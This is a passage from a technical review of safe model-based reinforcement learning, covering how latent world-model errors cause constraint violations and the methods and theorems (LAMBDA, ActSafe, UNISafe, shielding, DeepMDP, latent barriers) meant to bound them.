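2. If the model predicted no contact, run the encoder on the real images up to the collision and apply the safety classifier to the result. If the classifier now reports contact, the dynamics were probably wrong. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the encoder or the classifier.
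3. In simulation, replace the learned model with the true simulator and keep everything else the same. Any violations that remain have another cause.

The engineer needs to compare costs at each step, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in the total. If a method adds a safety margin for model error, the engineer can also remove only that margin and count the extra violations. Some of these may have causes other than model error, since a wider margin also protects against late braking.

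Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, used the comparison in step 2 to study how models rank plans. They ranked 300 action sequences from each of 64 starting states by the model's cost, first on the predicted outcomes and then on the real ones. With LeWorldModel, using real outcomes raised the rank correlation with the true physical error from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher, an arm-positioning task, so most of the ranking problem there came from the predictions. On PushT, where the agent pushes a block, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.63. On a cube-moving task, both correlations were near zero. The latent distance to the goal was itself a poor measure of success on that task, so better dynamics alone would not have helped.

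Min and colleagues also split the prediction error into a part shared by all plans from the same start and a part that differs between plans. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the part that differs still produced better rankings of the plans than correcting only the shared part. A low average prediction error is therefore weak evidence that planning with the model will select the right plan.

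### Violations that a perfect model would not prevent

Some violations would occur even if every prediction were correct. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can detect danger too late to avoid it, a weak backup policy can fail where a better one would succeed, and a limit on average cost can permit rare but serious collisions.

The search can also miss a good plan that the model would have ranked highly. Jia and colleagues tested this on 64 PushT tasks, where the planner failed 20 times. In 17 of those failures, the model ranked a known solution above all 900 recorded candidates, so the search had probably never tried anything as good. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the problem was the predictions. The cost function separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 on real outcomes, but only 0.54 on predicted ones. More search can help when the planner has missed a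 good plan, but when the predictions are wrong, it mostly finds plans that the model scores too highly.

A critic can underestimate future cost for reasons unrelated to the world model. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) corrects this with an extra cost based on the agent's memory. In its experiments, replacing that extra cost with a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3, so adding more cost isn't a reliable fix. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that violations can also happen when the designer leaves a hazard out of the cost function or when a motor responds differently from what the plan assumed.

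Few studies separate these causes. *Towards Safe World Models*, which draws on 163 works, reports that few studies follow a prediction through to its consequences and lists this as a main limitation of its evidence. It doesn't count them, so it supports calling them rare but not estimating a percentage. The 2026 planning experiments that do separate causes measure missed goals rather than safety violations. Among the studies of safe agents, He and colleagues compared their learned shield with one that used the true simulator, but the two shields also chose their rollouts differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate model error. The car test by Nakamura and colleagues comes closer. Its backup policy failed ten times with the latent model and four times without model error. If the other causes contributed equally in both cases, the latent model accounts for about six of the ten failures,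 but with so few failures that share is very uncertain.

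## Does caution about uncertain predictions prevent those violations?

Pessimism is the usual remedy for a search that favours overrated plans. The agent considers several outcomes that fit its data and judges each plan by one of the bad ones, so it accepts a plan only if the plan looks safe even when the model is somewhat wrong.

In the earlier example, the camera robot's model had a 5% chance of missing each of ten dangerous plans, and at least one of them looked safe in 40% of decisions. Suppose the robot now has five models and accepts a plan only if all five predict no contact. If the models make independent mistakes, the 40% drops to about 0.0003%. But the models usually learn from the same recordings. If 4% of dangers are of a kind missing from the recordings, and all five models fail to detect them, at least one dangerous plan still passes in about 34% of decisions. The stricter check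 also rejects more safe plans. If each model independently rejects 10% of safe plans, only 59% of them pass all five.

Caution therefore depends on a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data would remove. The estimate should rise where the model is wrong for lack of data but stay low where the outcome is random, as when a box on castors might roll either way however much data the robot has.

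### LAMBDA uses the worst of five models

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova et al., 2022) introduced LAMBDA, a Dreamer-style agent built around this idea. Training five separate RSSMs would take a lot of memory and computation, so LAMBDA trains one. It tracks how the network's weights move during training, fits a normal distribution to them and draws slightly different networks from that distribution.

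For each policy update, LAMBDA draws five models. Each one generates imagined rollouts of 15 steps from the same latent state under the same policy, and critics estimate the reward and cost beyond the last step. LAMBDA then takes the highest of the five reward estimates and, separately, the highest of the five cost estimates. If the models predict costs of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 4, the average is 1, but LAMBDA uses 4. It is trying to solve

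maximise over π and p: J^R(π, p), subject to max over p′ of J^C(π, p′) ≤ d

where p and p′ range over the plausible models and d is the budget. Optimism about reward encourages the agent to try behaviour that might pay off, while pessimism about cost holds it back where any of the five models predicts trouble. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the budget, much as in SafeDreamer.

As and colleagues assume that the set of plausible models contains the true dynamics. Even if it does, five sampled models give limited protection. If the true dynamics were a random draw from the same distribution as the five models, there would be a one in six chance that a fixed policy's true cost was higher than its cost under any of them.

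The LAMBDA tests used six simulated navigation tasks, with 64-by-64-pixel images and a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The costs below come from ten evaluation episodes after training.

| Task | Final cost per episode | Cost per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 38 |
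| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 46 |

After training, LAMBDA met the cost limit on all six tasks, and none of the three constrained model-free agents did. During training, however, its average cost was above the limit on five of the six tasks, and its total cost over a million steps on PointGoal1 was about 34,000. LAMBDA's training cost per step was 47% of an unconstrained agent's, compared with 40% and 41% for two model-free agents with Lagrangian constraints. Pessimism therefore did not make LAMBDA safer per training step than those two agents, although LAMBDA needed fewer steps to learn most tasks. The paper leaves safety during learning as an open question, so its evidence covers only safety after training.

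When the researchers replaced the maximum over five models with an average, the agent generally found less safe and less successful policies, and it failed to solve PointButton1. This change removes the optimism about reward as well as the pessimism about cost, so the comparison can't isolate how much pessimism contributed to the final costs.

Caution barely reduced LAMBDA's reward on the easier tasks, PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1, where it earned about as much as an unconstrained version. On PointPush1 both versions failed to learn the task, but LAMBDA succeeded once the researchers made the box partly transparent, so excessive caution did not cause its earlier failure.

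### ActSafe's theorem covers learning itself

A cautious agent avoids unfamiliar behaviour, so it may never collect the data that would show some of that behaviour to be safe. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the agent explore where its model is uncertain, but only with policies whose worst plausible cost stays within the budget.

The theoretical version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted next state μ and a standard deviation σ for every state and action. The standard deviation is small near recorded data and grows away from it. A dynamics function f counts as plausible if, for every state and action and in every coordinate,

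|μ(s, a) − f(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a)

The pessimistic cost P(π) is the highest expected cost of policy π under any plausible f. ActSafe starts with a set of policies known to be safe, and repeats three steps:

1. From the safe set, it picks the policy whose predicted trajectory has the largest total uncertainty.
2. It runs that policy for an episode and updates the model.
3. It adds a new policy π to the safe set if some safe policy π′ satisfies P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d, where D bounds how much the true costs of the two policies can differ.

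With a budget of 25 and a P(π′) of 15, the set can grow to include policies at a distance of up to 10. If more data lowers P(π′) to 12, the maximum distance rises to 13. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring for information and maximises reward.

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs from the first episode onwards has an expected cost of at most d. This holds because, if the true dynamics are among the plausible ones, the worst plausible cost can't be lower than the true cost, and D covers the difference between the old policy and the new one. Unlike LAMBDA's results, this guarantee covers safety during learning. But it limits expected cost, so a budget of 25 still permits some contact.

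This is a conditional guarantee about the environment, and its conditions are demanding:

- The agent observes the full state and knows the cost function.
- The dynamics and the cost have finite Lipschitz constants, and the noise is normally distributed.
- Someone supplies at least one safe policy at the start.
- The true dynamics belong to a particular class of smooth functions, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, with a bounded norm.

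The last condition ensures that, for a suitable β, the uncertainty bounds hold everywhere with the stated probability, which is what As and colleagues mean by a well-calibrated model. This calibration follows from an assumption about smoothness, whereas conformal calibration relies on a test on held-out data. The camera robot fits these conditions poorly because it doesn't observe the full state and its cost jumps from 0 to 1 on contact. The proof needs a smooth cost only when it compares two actions in the same state, so the jump may be a smaller obstacle than the incomplete view of the state.

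The expansion rule is also very restrictive over long episodes. With 1,000 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, the formula for D reaches 10 once the two policies' actions can shift the next state by an average of one hundred-thousandth of the noise's standard deviation. As and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is hard to implement for continuous states and actions, and they replace the rule with a simpler one that accepts any policy whose own pessimistic cost is within the budget. The safety argument still holds as long as the true dynamics are plausible and the agent can compute the worst case.

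ActSafe tests a Gaussian-process version of its agent on a pendulum and a cart with a pole, using direct measurements of the state and approximating the worst case with sampled trajectories. Over ten episodes of exploration, the agent incurred no cost. The same agent without pessimism did incur costs, as did OPAX, which explores without a constraint. The ActSafe agent ended with a lower reward than either.

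### The version of ActSafe that sees images

For images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of RSSMs and measures how much their predictions of the next latent state differ. It doesn't search for the worst plausible model. It adds ensemble disagreement to the predicted cost:

Σ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, and λ sets how pessimistic the estimate is (it is not the Lagrange multiplier of the earlier agents). For a suitable λ, this sum does overestimate the cost, but As and colleagues tune λ by hand.

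The choice of λ can change which route the robot takes. Suppose the route to the left of the box has a predicted cost of 0 and a total disagreement of 0.3, while the route to the right has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a total disagreement of 0.05. With λ = 1 the totals are 0.3 and 0.15, so the robot goes right. With λ = 0.1 they are 0.03 and 0.105, so it goes left. If all the models agree on a wrong prediction, the disagreement is zero, so no value of λ can correct the error.

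The image version also has no safe policy to start from, because a network with random weights can't predict which actions are safe. The agent therefore has a warm-up of 200,000 steps (200 episodes, or 4% of its 5 million training steps) during which the budget is not enforced. The theorem's guarantee of safety from the first episode would not apply to this agent even if the other assumptions held.

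The results after the warm-up are encouraging. On image-based navigation tasks with a limit of 25, ActSafe exceeded the limit far less, averaged over ten runs, than LAMBDA, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag and a model-free agent, though it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. On three further tasks with sparse rewards, it exceeded the limit only once.

BSRP-Lag generally did worse than LAMBDA here on both safety and reward, which conflicts with the SafeDreamer paper's ranking of these older agents. Each team ran the other's agent under its own settings, one with a limit of 2 and the other with a limit of 25, so neither comparison shows which agent is safer in general.

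Pessimism doesn't explain all of ActSafe's improvement. The agent also uses a log barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the pessimistic cost approaches the budget. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with LAMBDA's Lagrangian method but kept the warm-up data, the agent exceeded the budget during learning. In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulator before the researchers changed its motor and the floor's damping. With both the barrier and pessimism removed, it sometimes exceeded the budget after the change. Pessimism sometimes lowered the agent's reward.

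Caution can also speed up learning. In a cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, ActSafe found a good policy after 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. This is probably because the safety constraint kept ActSafe in a smaller region that contained the reward.

### UNISafe treats uncertain predictions as failures

A latent safety filter can fail for the same reason as a planner. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a car's world model is trained on data in which the car never enters a dangerous zone. When an imagined rollout reaches the zone, the model predicts that the car will be in a safe place in the next frame. A filter trained on such rollouts learns to treat driving into the zone as harmless. Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, counts a prediction as a failure when the model's uncertainty about it is too high, even if the safety classifier labels the predicted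 state safe.

To measure this uncertainty, UNISafe trains five small networks (ten in the car experiment) on the latent states of a finished RSSM. Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next latent state. The score u is a Jensen–Rényi divergence:

u = H(mixture of all predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The score is high when each network predicts a narrow range of values but the ranges barely overlap. Suppose two networks' predictions for one latent number are 10 units apart. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 1 unit, the score is 0.69, the maximum for two networks. If each has a standard deviation of 10 units, the score is only 0.12, because the predictions largely overlap. A measure based only on the means would give the same result in both cases, so it could not distinguish missing knowledge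 from ordinary randomness.

UNISafe then replaces the margin l(z) of the original filter with

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. Suppose the classifier gives a state a margin of 1, but u is 0.5 and ε is 0.4. With κ = 1, the new margin is −0.1, and the state counts as a failure. The critic learns its safety value from this margin in the usual way, so the filter intervenes while the robot can still avoid both known failures and unfamiliar situations.

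Conformal calibration sets the threshold ε using held-out recordings from the same source as the training data. It guarantees that, with a chosen probability, most predictions along a new drive of the same kind score below ε. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but not the share of unfamiliar dangers that the score misses, so it isn't a calibrated guarantee against violations.

In one car test, the world model learned from 1,000 safe drives that never entered the failure zone. The resulting filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, the share of safe states it recognised fell to 85%. Replacing the divergence with the plain spread of the means lowered balanced accuracy only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.93. A detector that used only the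 predicted latent state, without the action that led there, recognised just 56% of unsafe states. This fits the example of the car that jumps to safety, where the predicted state itself looks normal.

The difference between the uncertainty measures became clearer in a harder task. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, using images from two cameras. The researchers trained each filter on recordings and tested it from 1,000 random starting conditions.

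| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with spread of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the original latent filter, a difference too large to attribute to chance with this many runs. It also left more attempts unfinished and intervened about five times as often. With the cruder uncertainty measure, the arm left the task unfinished in 28% of runs, and the small further drop in failures could be due to chance. That version reacted to randomness as well as missing knowledge, so it was often cautious where caution had little benefit. The filter trained only on successes had to treat every failure as unfamiliar. It did worse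 than UNISafe, so uncertainty doesn't fully replace examples of failure.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real Franka arm playing *Jenga*, with 720 recordings that included 90 collapses of the tower. They replayed the actions from 50 failed attempts through each filter, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the original filter. UNISafe learns only from recordings, so these results concern safety after training. The paper offers no guarantee for the whole system, and it assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected appears in front of the cameras.

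### Disagreement can fall while the error grows

All three methods rely on uncertainty rising when a prediction goes wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds over long rollouts in an RSSM. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, including a running cheetah and a hopping robot, with five runs per task. An ensemble of five networks, similar to the one in UNISafe, estimated the uncertainty at each step.

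To compare latent states with reality, they trained an extra decoder to read the robot's body position from the latent state. Adding it had almost no effect on the agents' performance. They then ran 50-step imagined rollouts, carried out the same actions in the simulator and measured the distance between predicted and true body positions at each step. For each run, they started from the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and repeated every rollout ten times.

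In rollouts from familiar states, the position error grew while disagreement stayed low and flat. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, even though the error kept accumulating. When the model received a new image before each one-step prediction, its predictions stayed accurate in familiar situations and improved over time in unfamiliar ones.

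Berger and colleagues attribute this to "attractor behaviour", in which the rollout drifts towards latent states that are common in the training data. The networks agree on those states because they had plenty of training data for them, but the real robot is in a different state. To show the drift, they projected the latent states onto two dimensions and drew arrows for the typical direction of movement. A rollout from an unfamiliar state joined the main flow of the arrows. In a comparison model that predicts a cheetah's measured joint positions and speeds, an unfamiliar rollout became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high, which would at least have served as a warning.

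The evidence for the drift itself is qualitative, as the researchers acknowledge, and the comparison uses one cheetah task for the RSSM and a related one for the other model. Their choice of starting states also explains part of the fall in disagreement, because states picked for unusually high disagreement tend to show less of it afterwards. Rollouts from the familiar states are stronger evidence that disagreement doesn't track accumulated error. Their disagreement would tend to rise for the same reason, but it stayed low as the error grew.

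The drift also made the model too optimistic. Over 5,000 rollouts per task, it consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues suggest this happens because trained agents mostly record successful behaviour, so familiar states tend to be rewarding. They didn't measure constraint cost. If most recorded states are safe, the same drift could make an imagined rollout end on an empty stretch of floor when the same actions would actually cause a collision.

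### How exposed are the three designs?

*Biased Dreams* didn't test LAMBDA, ActSafe or UNISafe, but their rules suggest how the drift would affect them. LAMBDA's five models are variations of a single network, so they could all drift towards the same familiar states, and then even the highest of their five predicted costs would be too low. ActSafe's penalty is a sum over steps, so it stays small if disagreement disappears after the first few. UNISafe is better protected when disagreement rises briefly, because its safety value depends on the worst moment of a rollout, and one sufficiently uncertain prediction counts as a failure even if everything after it looks familiar. But if disagreement never rises, as in the rollouts from familiar states, UNISafe gives no warning either. In one 2026 test, its uncertainty score stayed low before a collision.

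Shorter rollouts should reduce the problem. LAMBDA's are 15 steps long, less than a third of the length Berger and colleagues tested, and UNISafe's are up to 30 steps long in the block task. While the robot is acting, UNISafe starts each check from the latest images and predicts only one step ahead, where disagreement is most informative. But its safety value comes from a critic trained on the longer imagined rollouts, so using new images doesn't remove errors the critic has already learned. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve this and that the latent dynamics may have to change.

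The experiments support using pessimism, particularly UNISafe's comparison with the same type of filter without an uncertainty score. But they don't show that the uncertainty score bounds model error. ActSafe's theorem assumes such a bound for a Gaussian process, while its image version has only the disagreement among several RSSMs and a hand-tuned λ. Low disagreement means that the camera robot's models agree about the route past the box, but they may all be wrong.

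## What can be proved about the real environment if the model error is bounded?

Disagreement between models can't supply a bound on their error, but suppose the operator of the camera robot has obtained a bound some other way. Several theorems then turn a statement about the model into a guarantee about the real room that holds if the bound does. The theorems differ mainly in how they measure the error, which determines whether anyone could check the bound for a robot that sees only images.

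### From one step to a whole drive

RECREG relies on the simplest kind of theorem. Suppose the model and the environment have the same states, and from every state the model's next-state probabilities are within α of the true ones in total variation distance. Then, under the same policy, the probability of a violation within H steps differs by at most Hα between the model and the environment.

To see why, imagine two robots that start in the same state, one in the room and one in the model. If two distributions are within α of each other, it is possible to draw one sample from each so that the samples are identical with a probability of at least 1 − α. The two robots can therefore move together, and at each step they separate with a probability of at most α. As long as they stay together, either both hit the box or neither does. The violation probabilities can differ only by the probability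 that the robots have separated:

|P_real − P_model| ≤ 1 − (1 − α)ᴴ ≤ Hα

Suppose the model predicts a 1% chance of touching the box over 20 steps, and α is 0.01. Then Hα is 0.2, so the true chance could be as high as 21%, or 19.2% by the tighter expression in the middle. A real room can come close to this limit. If the model omits wet patches on the floor that add a 1% chance of sliding into the box at each step, the true chance is about 19%.

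The table gives the largest difference that the tighter expression allows.

| Steps | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63.2% | 9.5% |

An error of 1% per step makes the guarantee nearly useless after a few hundred steps. To keep the difference in safety probability between the model and the real environment below one percentage point over an episode of 1,000 steps, the operator would need a per-step error α of about 0.00001.

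The argument works under a weaker assumption than the theorem's. The two robots can separate only in states that the real robot reaches, so it is enough for the error to average at most α over the steps of its real drives under this policy. The model may be badly wrong about a corridor the real robot never enters. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly suggests that the bound may only have to hold in the states that matter for safety.

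The calculation also assumes that the operator can tell which predicted states are violations. In practice a safety classifier decides this, and it can miss some. Let P̂ be the share of imagined rollouts that the classifier flags, and let q be the share of real drives with contact in which it would flag nothing. Then

P_real ≤ (P̂ + Hα) / (1 − q)

With q = 0.1, the 21% becomes 23.3%. False alarms only make the estimate more cautious. To be 95% confident that q is below 0.1, the operator needs 29 independent recordings of drives with contact, and the classifier must flag all of them.

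### The shielding theorem

Approximate model-based shielding, which estimates the risk of an action from imagined rollouts, combines this argument with a limit on sampling error. The theorem in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* starts from a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. It makes two demands:

- In every state, the KL divergence between the true and the learned next-state distribution is at most ε²/(2H²).
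- The shield draws at least (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) rollouts from the learned model.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of safe rollouts is then within ε of the true probability of staying safe for H steps. Half of this tolerance covers the model's error and half covers sampling error. By Pinsker's inequality, the condition on the KL divergence keeps the total variation distance at or below ε/(2H) at each step, so the model's error contributes at most ε/2 over H steps.

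The 2023 version of the theorem allowed a total variation distance of ε/H, twice the 2024 limit. Its proof bounds the model's effect on the violation probability by Hα/2. This bound fails in the wet floor example, where Hα/2 is 10% but the probabilities differ by about 18 percentage points. The proof compares how much of the drive the two systems spend in each state, but the chance of touching the box at least once depends on the whole drive. The 2024 proof repeats this step, but the theorem still holds because its condition is stricter, as the argument with the two robots confirms.

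With the published settings of ε = 0.09, δ = 0.01 and a look-ahead of 30 steps, the theorem requires a KL divergence of at most 0.0000045 nats in every state, about 220,000 times smaller than DreamerV3's cut-off of 1 nat. If the next state were normally distributed and the model had the correct standard deviation, its mean could be off by at most 0.3% of that standard deviation. For a robot whose next position has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the limit is 0.03 millimetres.

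The theorem also requires 1,309 rollouts per check, but the experiments used 512. That would be enough if the rollouts came from the true dynamics, since a separate theorem requires only 328 in that case. With a learned model, sampling error may use only half of the tolerance, so 512 rollouts guarantee a failure probability of at most about 25% instead of 1%.

The experiments don't check the condition on the model either. Both papers count violations and measure reward. The 2024 paper doesn't measure how far the learned dynamics are from the simulator's, and it acknowledges that the condition may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space well enough. The 2023 paper tested DreamerV3 on five Atari games, with one run per game. Shielding reduced violations by 21% in *Enduro*, the smallest reduction, and by 97% in *Kung-Fu Master*, the largest.

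The counts also suggest that the shield's limit of 10% per 30 steps didn't hold throughout training. In *Enduro*, the shielded agent committed 132,147 violations in 10 million steps, an average of 0.4 per 30 steps. Some of these came early in training, when none of the learned components worked well, and violations may have clustered, so the count alone can't show how often the limit failed.

Even if both conditions held, the guarantee would have gaps. It applies to one check at a time, so at δ = 0.01 an episode with 1,000 checks could contain ten bad estimates on average. It also doesn't cover the critics that stand in for the second half of the look-ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli claim safety after an override only if the backup policy has converged.

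### Who could measure total variation?

In a small environment with a finite number of states, the operator could count. The 2023 paper estimates each transition probability from how often an action led from one state to another. To bring the total variation distance below α for one state, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it requires

(|S|² / α²) · ln( 2|S||A| / δ )

tries of every action that the policy uses with more than negligible probability. Here |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. In a grid world with four possible next squares, |S| can be 4. With five actions and α = δ = 0.01, the robot must try each action about 1.3 million times in each square. At the α of 0.0015 that corresponds to the shield's published settings, it must try each one about 59 million times. Someone with a fast simulator could do this for a small grid, but nobody could do it with a real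 robot.

Counting visits to each state is impractical when latent states are learned from images. The random part of DreamerV3's latent state has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which makes about 10⁴⁸ combinations, so the operator will almost never see the same one twice. Comparing the true and predicted distributions in one state would require many next images from exactly that state, which a real robot can't return to. A simulator can, but then the operator could run the safety check in the simulator itself.

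Total variation also doesn't account for how far apart two outcomes are. If the real robot always stops 30 centimetres from the box and the model always predicts 30.1, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so α is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Random noise reduces this problem, but a latent state has many numbers and their errors add up. If the model predicts 230 independent numbers and its mean for each is off by only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the total variation distance for the whole latent state is about 0.55.

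Both shielding papers include a theorem that the divergence between the true and predicted distributions of the environment's hidden state is never greater than the divergence between the corresponding distributions of latent states. A small error in latent space would therefore mean a small error in the predicted hidden state. But the theorem assumes that the latent state contains everything the images and actions so far reveal about the hidden state. If the latent state omits a detail, such as a box behind the robot, the safety guarantee needs a separate margin for it.

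### Measuring errors by distance

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved multiplied by the distance it travels. If the model predicts that the robot will stop 1 millimetre from where it really stops, the Wasserstein distance is 1 millimetre.

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, used this distance to link a latent model to its environment. A DeepMDP consists of an encoder, a predictor for the reward and a predictor for the next latent state. It is trained without any requirement to reconstruct the image. Gelada and colleagues state their results for reward, but the mathematics is the same for a constraint cost. In the global version, L_c is the largest error in the predicted cost over all states and actions. L_p is the largest Wasserstein distance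 between the predicted next latent state and the one that the encoder would produce from the real next state. For any policy that acts on latent states, the expected discounted costs in the model and the environment then satisfy

|J_real − J_model| ≤ (L_c + γ K L_p) / (1 − γ)

K is the steepest slope of the model's expected future cost as a function of the latent state. At each step, the model's error in the current cost is at most L_c. Its average error in the next latent state is at most L_p, which changes the expected future cost by at most K·L_p. Adding these errors over all discounted steps gives the division by 1 − γ.

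With γ = 0.99, K = 10 and both errors at 0.001, the predicted and true expected discounted costs differ by at most 1.09. A policy with a predicted cost of 2 therefore has a true cost of at most 3.09. This bound is too large to place a useful limit on the probability of a violation.

The weak point is K. For the policy that is best in the model, Gelada and colleagues show that K is at most

K_c / (1 − γK_p)

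where K_c is the steepest slope of the predicted cost and K_p says how much the distance between two latent states can grow in one step. The formula requires K_p to be below 1/γ, a condition much like the one in LatentCBF's smoothness theorem. Gelada and colleagues call it relatively strong, though it becomes unnecessary if episodes end after a fixed time.

A collision cost fits this badly because it jumps from 0 to 1. If a near miss and a contact are 0.01 apart in latent space, K_c is at least 100. If distances between latent states neither grow nor shrink, K_p is 1, and the formula gives K = 10,000. With the same errors of 0.001, the bound on the difference is about 990, even though the discounted cost can never exceed 100. An encoder could reduce K_c by moving contacts and near misses further apart, but this would usually increase L_p too, because it also stretches the prediction errors.

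Gelada and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for total variation. It uses the largest possible value in place of the slope, so it still holds when the cost jumps. The operator must therefore either bound the total variation error, which is hard to measure, or rely on a smoothness condition that collisions tend to break.

### Losses measured on the agent's own drives

Nobody can find the largest error over all possible camera images by testing. Gelada and colleagues therefore also prove a local version, in which L_c and L_p are averages over the states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment. The same formula then bounds the average difference between true and predicted future cost over those visits.

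The operator could estimate these averages from recordings of real drives made with the final policy, because a different policy visits different states. The theory also assumes that the agent observes the full state. For the camera robot, the whole history of images and actions can serve as the state, and the cost becomes the expected cost given that history.

Measuring L_p still takes some care, because each recorded step shows only one of the possible next states. The operator can draw one prediction from the model and measure its distance from the latent state that the encoder infers using the next image. Averaged over many steps, this distance is at least L_p, because the Wasserstein distance uses the pairing of the two distributions that gives the smallest average distance, while the operator's samples are paired at random. It may be much larger. If a box on castors rolls left or right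 with equal probability and the model predicts exactly that, half of the sampled predictions still put the box on the wrong side. Gelada and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by treating both the environment and the model as deterministic, so that the Wasserstein distance is the distance between two points.

The guarantee also depends on the number of recordings. Suppose latent distances can't exceed 1 and the operator has 10,000 independent transitions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the operator can be 95% confident that the true average is at most 0.012 above the measured one. The bound multiplies this margin by γK/(1 − γ), which is 990 when K = 10 and γ = 0.99. So even if the measured error were zero, the costs could differ by about 12. Reducing this to 1 takes about 1.5 million transitions, each from a different drive, because steps from the same drive aren't independent.

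The local bound also gives the least protection in rare, dangerous states. An average over visited states can be small even if the model is badly wrong in the few moments when the robot is close to the box. Another theorem in *DeepMDP* limits how much the true values of two states can differ when the encoder gives them the same latent state. In the global version, the limit is twice the bound above, so an encoder with zero losses can't merge a harmless state with a dangerous one. In the local version, the limit grows in inverse proportion to how often the policy visits each state. For a state that takes up one step in 10,000, the theorem multiplies the average bound of 1.09 by 10,000, which makes the limit too loose to be useful in practice.

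The experiments in *DeepMDP* used images. On a synthetic task, the learned model recovered the simple structure behind high-dimensional observations. On Atari games, training a DeepMDP alongside an ordinary agent greatly improved performance. These results support using the method to learn useful latent states, but the experiments concern reward, and none involves a safety constraint.

For the camera robot, the local version is still the most practical of these results to check. The operator can measure both losses from drives, and K depends only on the learned networks, so an engineer could in principle bound it without moving the robot. The local version's guarantee concerns average cost over typical situations.

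### A margin for the latent barrier

A safety guarantee based on a control barrier function can hold without a limit on the number of steps. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a barrier that holds in latent space also protects the real system. The paper describes the real system and the latent model as deterministic functions. A controller chooses actions based on the latent state that the encoder E computes from the real state.

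Lutkus and colleagues measure model error by comparing two ways of computing the next latent state. The first is to let the real system take a step and then encode the result, and the second is to encode the current state and then let the latent model take the step. The error η is the largest distance between the two results over all real states in the region of interest. They also define an error in the original state space, and their theorems work with either one.

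In the latent model, the barrier function h meets the same kind of condition as in LatentCBF:

h(next) ≥ (1 − β) h(now)

Here β is above 0 and at most 1. If L is the steepest slope of h, a prediction error of η can change h by at most Lη. The real system therefore satisfies the weaker condition

h(next) ≥ (1 − β) h(now) − Lη

The value of h can now drop below zero, but if it starts at or above −Lη/β, it never falls below that level. When h is exactly −Lη/β, the first term raises it by Lη and the second lowers it by the same amount. If every latent state with h ≥ −Lη/β is safe, the real system also stays safe.

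For the camera robot, suppose h is the clearance to the box in centimetres minus a chosen minimum, so that L is 1. With a prediction error of 0.5 centimetres per step and β = 0.1, the margin Lη/β is 5 centimetres. To keep the robot at least 10 centimetres from the box, the designer sets the minimum in h to 15 centimetres. The margin is ten times the error of a single step because with a small β the corrections are gentle, and errors can accumulate until the corrections balance them. A larger β reduces the margin but lets the robot approach the barrier faster, so the controller must be able to brake hard enough.

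The margin doesn't grow with the length of the drive. The bound with two robots gives no information about what happens after they first separate. Here the controller works from a newly encoded state at every step, so it can correct an earlier error before it grows. But the theorem requires a limit η on the largest error, and a single step above that limit can break the guarantee.

The conditions are as follows:

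- The latent dynamics error is at most η for every real state in the region.
- The barrier inequality holds for every latent state in the corresponding region, and h has a slope of at most L.
- The set of latent states with h ≥ −Lη/β isn't empty and contains only safe latent states.
- The real system starts in that set.

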